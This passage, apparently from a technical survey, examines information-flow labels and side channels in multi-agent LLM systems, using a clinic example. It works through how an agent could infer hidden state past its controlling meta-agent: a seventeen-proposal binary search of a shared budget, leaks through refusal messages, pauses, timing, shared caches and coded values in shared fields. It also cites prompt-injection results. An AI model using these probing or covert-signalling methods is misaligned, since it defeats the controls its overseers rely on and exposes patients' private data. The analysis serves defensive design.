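Most of the drawbacks of labelling arise because we can't yet track data precisely inside a model. In an ordinary program, software can follow a secret between variables and leave unrelated variables unlabelled. A model mixes everything in its context to produce each reply. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) write in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that for now we can only assume that the labels of all the inputs apply to the output. Once the clinic's agent has read one clinical note, even a reply that gives the opening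 hours counts as confidential.

Costa and colleagues describe an attempt by Siddiqui and colleagues to label replies more precisely. The method looks for a smaller set of messages sufficient to produce a comparable reply, regenerates the reply from those messages and uses only their labels. FIDES doesn't use this method.

FIDES restricts the direct copying of secret data into public places, a property called explicit secrecy, but it doesn't provide noninterference. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still learn a little about the secret data. Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive because it would in effect forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

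*Label creep* is the gradual spread of restrictive labels. Microsoft lists it as a limitation of the Agent Framework version, in which one untrusted bug report makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer removes the report from the context.

### A simulation of label creep

Dividing the work among several agents should slow the spread, because each agent has its own context. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how much this could help, without running a language model.

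1. It generated a task of 20 tool calls, some of which needed the results of others, and distributed the calls at random among the agents, usually five.
2. It marked some of the calls as sensitive.
3. It carried out the calls in an order that respected the dependencies. If a call needed another agent's result, the result travelled along the shortest path between the two agents.
4. Any agent that made a sensitive call, or that received or passed on sensitive context, became sensitive and stayed so.

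They measured the loss of usefulness as

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{number of calls that introduce or run under a sensitive label}}{\text{total number of calls}}.$$

The layouts compared were a mesh, where every agent has a direct link to every other; a ring, where each agent has two neighbours; a star, where all messages go through a hub; a hierarchy; and five random networks. The baseline was an ideal network for each task, with only the links that the task needed.

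Denser networks lost less utility. Across nine layouts, the rank correlation between utility loss and density (the share of possible direct links that exist) was −0.96. In a sparse network, results pass through agents that don't need them, and those agents become sensitive too. With four sensitive calls, the star lost about five percentage points more utility than the ideal network, the hierarchy four and the ring three.

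Increasing the number of agents from 5 to 20 also reduced the loss, but in a mesh it raises the number of links to monitor from 10 to 190. Assigning the sensitive calls to particular agents, instead of spreading them at random, helped in every layout. None of these measures eliminated the loss, even in the ideal network.

The correlation rests on only nine layouts and largely follows from the simulation's rules, since fewer detours mean fewer agents exposed along the way. The measure of loss is also only a stand-in, because a call with a sensitive label may still be allowed, so real agents might complete many of the tasks counted as lost.

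The results about agents and tools, which are more relevant to slices, suggest that a builder should prefer many narrow roles and avoid mixing sensitive and ordinary fields in one role. Sterling's Role Derivation groups processes whose footprints overlap, without regard to sensitivity, so it could produce a role that handles both appointment times and clinical notes. Under label checks, an agent in that role couldn't send a routine reminder after it had received the notes, whereas a separate reminder agent could.

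Agentic Redux looks like a star with the meta-agent as its hub. That was the worst of the four standard layouts in the example above, but its penalty probably wouldn't apply here. In the simulation, a sensitive hub makes everything it passes on sensitive, but the meta-agent could keep a separate label for each field, so that each role received only the labels of the fields in its slice. The simulated agents also kept their labels until the end of the task. If the software emptied each agent's conversation between calls, labels couldn't build up there.

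### Recovering from a block

APPA, Kravchenko and colleagues' system, is meant to let an agent continue after a blocked call. It checks each call twice. Before the call runs, APPA works out the label the context would have afterwards. This matters for a tool that reads a confidential file and e-mails it in one step, because the context might still be public when the call begins. APPA then checks the result before allowing it into the context. This second check would be a natural place to enforce a footprint.

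If a call fails, APPA looks for a permitted way to make it possible. The agent might have to complete an earlier step, get one-time approval for that exact call or have trusted software redact the data. The agent can also read risky data in a *branch*, a temporary copy of the conversation. For example, a branch could read an outsider's bug report and return only a ticket number, a severity and the name of a component. The software then discards the branch, and the main conversation keeps its old label if the policy accepts values in that form. An attacker could still make the branch return the wrong severity.

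APPA treats the label of an unlabelled result as unknown, which is safer than treating the result as public. The agent can work with the data, but a sink whose policy depends on the missing label blocks the data unless an approved process can supply the label.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on 20 office workflows of their own. APPA completed 87% to 91% of runs, and no attack succeeded. Two configurations of FIDES completed 36% to 46%, and attacks succeeded in 26% to 35% of runs. The comparison is unfair to FIDES because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote its policies themselves and left out several of the workflows' requirements, such as the exact recipient of a message. The tests of APPA's own parts are more informative. With one of the models, most completed runs depended on recovery, since completion fell from nearly 90% to 56.5% without branches and to 35.0% without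 the suggested remedies. No attack succeeded in either case.

### Memory that keeps its labels

Labels can also follow data from one request to the next. In an example from Girrens and Wang, an agent saves the details of an invoice on Monday, including a bank account that an attacker has inserted. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. If the saved details had lost their label, the payment would go through.

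Their system, SPA, saves each result with its label. A model writes a complete plan for each request before any tool runs. It receives only descriptions of the saved results. The software then checks the labels throughout the plan and rejects the whole plan if any step breaks a policy. The clinic could store results this way to keep David's old tier out of a later prompt, although a description such as "note about David's relapse" would reveal as much as the note.

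Girrens and Wang used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, on AgentDojo and on a version that splits each task into several requests.

| Benchmark | Tasks completed, without → with label checks | Successful attacks, without → with label checks |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 53.0% → 29.0% | 0.4% → 0.0% |
| Split into several requests | 62.5% → 35.3% | 0.3% → 0.2% |

Judging by these figures, the labels don't seem worth using, since they prevented very few attacks and almost halved the number of completed tasks. Planning before any tool runs had already stopped nearly all the attacks. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack they used is a weak test of instructions or values that lie dormant in memory, which is where labels ought to help most.

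### Leaks through ordinary requests

FIDES and SPA are mainly defences against planted text, but an outsider can also get private data by asking for it cleverly. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which an outsider shares a page of true and invented facts about a person and asks the agent to clean it up. The agent removes the false entries, which reveals that the remaining ones are true, so it discloses private data without writing any. In another attack, the outsider invites the agent to fill in its part of a shared document.

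The FlowSeal defence labels private records by owner and intercepts every call that writes or shares data. It has to let harmless messages through even after the agent has read private records, so it uses a separate model to judge whether the outgoing text derives from those records. That model receives only the text and the records, and outputs "safe" or "blocked".

The table compares FlowSeal with a prompt that tells the agent to verify identity and obtain consent before sharing anything.

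| Measure | Consent prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Private items leaked, page clean-up | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Private items leaked, shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Harmless requests completed | 44.7% | 72.4% |

Much of this depends on the separate model. When Shim and colleagues removed it and blocked every message to an unapproved recipient, leakage through the shared document was 1.3%, but the agent completed none of the harmless requests. When they let those messages through instead, leakage rose to 24.9%. Labels identified the messages that might contain private data, and a model still had to decide which ones did. (Shim and colleagues write that FIDES leaves all its enforcement to the model, but its policy check is ordinary code.)

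FlowSeal is also overcautious. In a test where the data's owner would agree to share it if asked, the agent using FlowSeal disclosed only 32.7% of the items it should have, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% under four other defences. It disclosed less because it asked for consent less often.

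## What an agent can infer without reading outside its slice

In the page clean-up attack, an outsider learned private facts by seeing which entries the agent deleted. An agent can learn about hidden state in much the same way, by seeing which of its proposals the meta-agent approves. Proposition 1 doesn't rule this out, because it covers only a single call, and the meta-agent's decision after the call depends on the whole state.

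Let $s'$ be the state after the meta-agent has dealt with action $a$ in state $s$. For confinement to last from one call to the next, it would at least have to be true that

$$\text{project}_D(s_1,r) = \text{project}_D(s_2,r) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{project}_D(s_1',r) = \text{project}_D(s_2',r)$$

for every action $a$ that the agent could propose. A shared spending cap breaks this condition. Suppose $40,000 remains in one state and $30,000 in another, and the agent's slice shows only its own spending, which is zero in both. If the agent proposes to spend $32,768, the meta-agent approves in the first state and rejects in the second. The two slices now differ, so Proposition 1 allows the agent to act differently from then on.

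### Seventeen proposals

An agent can use this to find the exact balance. Suppose several agents share a cap of $100,000, the others have spent $60,000, and this agent has spent nothing. It may propose any whole-dollar amount. It proposes $65,536, then $32,768, and keeps halving the amount until it reaches $1.

| Proposal | Answer | Own spending afterwards | Possible starting balance |
|---|---|---|---|
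| 65,536 | Rejected | 0 | 0 to 65,535 |
| 32,768 | Approved | 32,768 | 32,768 to 65,535 |
| 16,384 | Rejected | 32,768 | 32,768 to 49,151 |
| 8,192 | Rejected | 32,768 | 32,768 to 40,959 |
| 4,096 | Approved | 36,864 | 36,864 to 40,959 |
| 2,048 | Approved | 38,912 | 38,912 to 40,959 |
| 1,024 | Approved | 39,936 | 39,936 to 40,959 |
| 512, 256, 128 | All rejected | 39,936 | 39,936 to 40,063 |
| 64 | Approved | 40,000 | 40,000 to 40,063 |
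| 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 | All rejected | 40,000 | 40,000 |

The approved amounts add up to the hidden balance: $32,768 + $4,096 + $2,048 + $1,024 + $64 = $40,000. The method works for any balance up to the cap because every whole number is a sum of different powers of two, and each answer shows whether one of those powers belongs in the sum. If the agent knows the cap, it can also subtract the balance from it to find that the others have spent $60,000.

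The agent doesn't need a memory, because its own spending is in its slice and that field contains the answer after the last proposal. It does need to know which amount to propose next, but it can get that from the timestamps in the oracle trace, for example by proposing 65,536 at 9:00 and 32,768 at 9:01.

The main drawback for the agent is that it can't establish the exact balance without spending all of it, because only an approval shows that money is available. If it can cancel purchases and get refunds, it can put the money back afterwards, but other agents' proposals will have been rejected in the meantime. Rejections cost nothing and are enough to establish an upper limit. The result is also unreliable if another agent spends money between proposals.

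An ordinary billing agent is unlikely to try this on its own, but an attacker who controlled one through prompt injection might. By Theorem 1, the agent would still stay within the cap, but the theorem doesn't limit what the agent could learn by trying.

### How much one answer can reveal

There are 100,001 possible balances from 0 to 100,000. Identifying one takes $\log_2 100{,}001$, or about 16.6 bits, so a method that relies on yes-or-no answers needs at least 17 of them to guarantee finding the balance.

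The meta-agent has three possible answers, because it can also escalate a proposal to a person. After $n$ proposals there are at most $3^n$ different sequences of answers, so they can reveal at most

$$n \log_2 3 \approx 1.58\,n \text{ bits},$$

however cleverly the agent chooses its proposals. This is a case of a more general limit in *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025), which is that $T$ exchanges can reveal at most $T$ times what one exchange can carry. If the cap's invariant escalated some proposals and rejected others, the lower limit on the number of proposals would fall from 17 to 11.

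In Sterling's formal model, the answer goes to the surrounding program, and the agent sees only its next slice. A rejection and an escalation both leave the domain state unchanged, so the agent can't distinguish them, except possibly by a delay.

An approval can reveal more than the bound suggests. The function that applies an approved action takes the whole domain state as input, and its definition allows it to set fields in the agent's slice to values that depend on hidden fields. Suppose that approving a claim also adds the date of the next covered test to the claim history. If that date were one week away, the billing agent could infer that David is in the lowest abstinence tier.

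A written reason can reveal even more. Sterling defines both rejections and escalations to include a text message of any length. If the message for the first proposal said that $65,536 would exceed the cap by $25,536, the agent could immediately calculate the balance. Even naming only the failed invariant would give the agent extra information. The security-disclosure example has nine invariants, so one approval and two kinds of refusal for each invariant would allow 19 different replies, or about 4.2 bits. The meta-agent also checks the invariants in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, so the agent can infer from the name that all the earlier invariants passed.

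Small additions of this kind can greatly reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) tested attacks on seven language models and found that this number was inversely proportional to the information leaked by each answer. When the output also included the model's reasoning or word probabilities, each answer leaked about half a bit more, and the median number of queries needed to get the model to break its rules fell from thousands to tens.

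### Refused writes in multilevel databases

Military database designers faced the same problem decades ago. In a multilevel secure database, each piece of data has a classification, such as unclassified or secret, and users see only what their clearance allows. *Honest Databases That Can Keep Secrets* (Sandhu and Jajodia, 1991) describes a database that records the destination of a starship, the Enterprise. A user with secret clearance has entered the destination as Rigel. Unclassified users see an empty field, and one of them tries to enter Talos.

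The database could reject the update, but that would reveal that a secret destination exists. It could let Talos replace Rigel, but that would destroy the secret data. The remaining option is *polyinstantiation*, which means keeping both versions and using each user's clearance to decide what they see. Unclassified users see only Talos, while users with secret clearance see two rows for the same ship.

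Sandhu and Jajodia call the leak through a refusal a signaling channel. They distinguish it from a covert channel, which results from how a particular system works. A signaling channel is inherent in the rules, so every correct implementation has it. The leak through the shared cap is a signaling channel, so better code in the meta-agent won't remove it.

The problem also arises with rules other than budgets. According to Blaustein, Jajodia and colleagues (*NCSC Technical Report*, 1996), enforcing a rule over data at several levels creates a signaling channel in most cases. Two of Sterling's invariants for security disclosure show how. One requires that each CVE identifier, a public catalogue number for a security flaw, belong to only one flaw. If the meta-agent rejects an identifier for this reason, the agent learns that another record already has it. The other limits how many reports one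 software maintainer may receive in a given period, so an agent can learn from a rejection that the organisation has found other flaws in the same maintainer's work.

Polyinstantiation prevents the leak but makes the data harder to trust. Blaustein and colleagues describe a database in which several rows share the same ship names. Some rows are cover stories, some are mistakes, and in one case two different ships have the same name. In an emergency, somebody has to use these rows to work out which ships are actually nearby. One early design could turn a single row into four when a user changed two values, and an administrator then had to remove any spurious rows.

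For a budget, polyinstantiation would be worse than the leak. The agent would see its $65,536 purchase as approved, while the real accounts showed no payment. A database can store two destinations for a ship, but it can't make a supplier both paid and unpaid. In the clinic, the billing agent would have a false record that AHCCCS covers David's second test and might tell him so, which is the mistake Agentic Redux was built to prevent.

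Sandhu and Jajodia propose a different remedy, a special value called "restricted". Before entering a secret destination, the user logs in at the unclassified level and marks the field as restricted. Unclassified users can no longer change the field, and they can infer that its true value is secret. But a trusted person has decided to disclose that much, and a malicious program can't remove the mark without a special privilege. Similarly, a manager could close the budget to all agents at a chosen time. Later rejections would reveal only that the budget was closed, but any money left in it would go unused.

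Sandhu and Jajodia present the "restricted" value as a way to keep both secrecy and integrity. Spalka and Cremers, in *Confidentiality vs Integrity in Secure Databases*, argue that there can never be a trade-off between the two, because integrity is fundamental to every database. Agentic Redux does give up some secrecy for integrity, since its meta-agent enforces every invariant even when a refusal reveals something. That seems right for the clinic, where a false promise of coverage could leave a patient with a bill, but builders should know that they are making this trade-off.

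### Defences for a shared rule

The most reliable defence is to replace the shared rule with separate rules that each agent's own data can satisfy. Marks (1999) developed this approach for multilevel databases in *Enforcing Integrity While Maintaining Secrecy*. A rule that covers several levels often has a stricter substitute, made of simpler rules that never require data classified higher than the data being changed. Any state that satisfies the simpler rules also satisfies the original.

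For two agents with spending $x_A$ and $x_B$, the simpler rules are quotas:

$$x_A \leq q_A, \qquad x_B \leq q_B, \qquad q_A + q_B \leq 100{,}000.$$

If agent A's quota is fixed or in its slice, every answer it gets about spending depends only on data it already has, so the answers reveal nothing about agent B.

Quotas leave money unused when one agent needs more than its share and another needs less. In Sterling's budget example, agent A's only possible purchase costs $45,000 and agent B's costs $60,000. No division of $100,000 covers both, so one agent could never buy anything, even if the other never spent its quota. The clinic could move unused money between quotas each month, but every change based on actual spending would reveal something about that spending.

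Some rules have no useful substitute within the agent's slice. The number of definitive tests AHCCCS covers depends on the patient's tier. A billing agent that can't read the tier can be sure of staying within the limit only if it applies the strictest tier's limit to every patient, and some patients would then miss tests that AHCCCS would have paid for.

*Vaguer refusals* are worth having because they remove the information in the written reason. They don't stop the agent from learning through the 17 proposals, because it only needs to see whether each one was approved. The builder can't hide that, since the agent needs to know whether a purchase went through to do its job.

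*Limits on proposals* reduce the total leak, but an agent can still learn a rough figure. With a limit of five, the agent in the example would learn that the balance was between $36,864 and $40,959. A low limit also prevents an honest agent from retrying after a mistake.

Restricting the amounts may be more useful. If agents can spend only in multiples of $10,000, they can use proposals to distinguish just 11 levels of the balance, which is about 3.5 bits. The clinic could also require a real invoice for each purchase, so that an agent can't choose amounts to learn about the balance. Neither measure would interfere much with ordinary work.

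*Measuring the leak in bits* helps a builder decide whether such limits are strict enough. A report from the US National Computer Security Center describes a measure by Denning and Morgenstern. If $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about a secret $y$, and $H_x(y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once somebody knows $x$, then

$$\text{INFER}(x \to y) = \frac{H(y) - H_x(y)}{H(y)}.$$

The measure is 0 if $x$ reveals nothing about $y$ and 1 if it reveals $y$ completely. If all balances are equally likely at the start, the initial uncertainty is 16.6 bits. After five answers, 4,096 balances remain, or 12 bits of uncertainty, so the measure is about 0.28. It reaches 1 after all 17 answers.

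The low score after five answers is misleading, because an agent that knows the balance to within about $4,000 probably knows all it needs. Denning and Morgenstern pointed out that the remaining uncertainty is difficult or impossible to determine. That uncertainty depends on what the agent already knows. If it knows that the only other agent can spend either $60,000 or nothing, there are two possible balances, and a single rejection is enough to identify the right one. The measure also doesn't account for how much computation the inference would take.

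Another weakness is that bits don't measure the harm a disclosure does. All 16.6 bits about a budget may matter less than the one bit that reveals whether David has relapsed. A limit of 20 bits a day might be strict enough for the budget, but it would let the billing agent test the tiers of 20 patients a day. For a sensitive yes-or-no fact, the builder should ask whether any answer depends on it at all.

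### Shared fields, timing and pauses

Sterling's model expressly permits agents to pass information through a field in both their footprints. A field with $k$ possible values can carry up to $\log_2 k$ bits each time it changes. A yes-or-no field can carry one bit and a choice of date within a year about 8.5 bits, while free text has no practical limit. The invariants don't stop two agents from using such a field to send coded messages, because an invariant tests whether a value is allowed, regardless of why the agent chose it.

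The model also includes the timing and order of calls, as entries in the oracle trace. Sterling assumes that nothing in the trace depends on the domain state, which excludes timing leaks by definition. A real scheduler could easily break this assumption, for example by calling the billing agent whenever a patient's tier changes. The agent's slice doesn't contain the tier, but an unexpected call is evidence that the tier has changed. Calling each agent at fixed times, whether or not anything has happened, would prevent this leak but add some delay and some unnecessary calls.

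The meta-agent's response time could also reveal roughly which invariant failed. It stops at the first failure, so a quick refusal suggests one near the start of the list. The difference would usually be tiny compared with the time an LLM takes to reply, and the software can hide it by testing every invariant before it answers.

Pauses for human review are much easier to notice. When the meta-agent escalates a proposal, the formal model stops all other activity until a person has decided, so that the decision applies to current data. Sterling says this matches clinical practice, where everyone waits for the supervising doctor. But medical practice and the AHCCCS rules require a person to decide how to respond to a relapse, so if the timestamps show that work on David's case stopped for three hours, the billing agent has good reason to suspect a relapse.

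The pause is part of the design, so the builder has to hide it. Giving agents the date but not the time would hide a short pause. Running the billing agent only once a day would hide most pauses.

The audit log could reveal far more than a pause, and Sterling leaves the log's confidentiality out of scope. When a person resolves an escalated case by changing the state, the log entry includes the entire new state, so an agent with access to the log could read state outside its slice directly. The log and any summary or dashboard based on it should be outside every agent's footprint.

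### Caches shared between users

The model server that processes an agent's prompts usually has a cache. It can store the intermediate calculations for one prompt and reuse them for a later prompt that begins with the same text, so the later reply starts sooner. Someone who sends a guess at another user's text and measures the delay may be able to tell whether that text was in the cache.

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) tested for prompt caching at 17 companies that sell access to models. It detected caching at eight of them, and at seven it found a cache shared among all customers. For Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, it found sharing only within each customer's organisation, as the companies' documentation stated. Eight is a minimum, since the audit failed to detect DeepSeek's cache from response times even though DeepSeek's replies showed that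 it was in use.

*Where the Savings Go* (2026) reports that commercial services now limit caches to an organisation, a workspace or an account. This prevents leaks between companies, but not between roles in one company. If the clinic's billing and clinical agents share an account, they may also share a cache.

The danger to the clinic is probably small. Cached text speeds up only a prompt with the same beginning, and the two roles have different instructions. An LLM also can't measure the delay before its own reply unless the software gives it the times. To exploit the cache, somebody would need control over whole prompts and an accurate clock. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) adds that the signal's strength depends on the length of the shared text, the size of the model, the system load and the hardware.

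*Mirage* (2026) notes that giving each user a separate cache eliminates timing signals between users but loses the savings from text they have in common. Roles with different instructions have little text in common, so separating their caches loses little. The clinic could use a separate workspace for each role if its provider keeps the caches of different workspaces apart. If it runs its own models with vLLM, a model-serving program, it can add a different secret value, called a salt, to each role's cache entries so that one role's requests never match another's entries.

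A *semantic cache* is more dangerous because it can pass on content directly. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) explains that this kind of cache stores earlier results and reuses them when another user asks a similar question. If the clinical agent has asked why David had a second test, the billing agent could ask a similar question and get the same answer, including his relapse. That would break the slice rule outright, so each role needs its own semantic cache.

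All these cache leaks are outside the scope of Sterling's proofs.

### Inference from another agent's behaviour

An agent's behaviour might also reveal hidden data that the agent never discloses. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) tested this on 244 pairs of runs. The two runs in a pair differed only in a piece of private data, which neither disclosed. A simple statistical model used 33 features of the agents' behaviour to distinguish the two runs. Its accuracy was 50.2% at the first of three reported stages, 56.6% at the second and 50.0% at the last, compared with 50% for guessing.

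The 56.6% was too high to be chance, but the paper attributes it to how the researchers generated the runs, not to the private data. A better test would generate the runs in random order or repeat each scenario several times. The result is mildly reassuring about accidental traces, but it doesn't apply to an agent that deliberately signals through its behaviour or one that tests a hidden limit with its own proposals.
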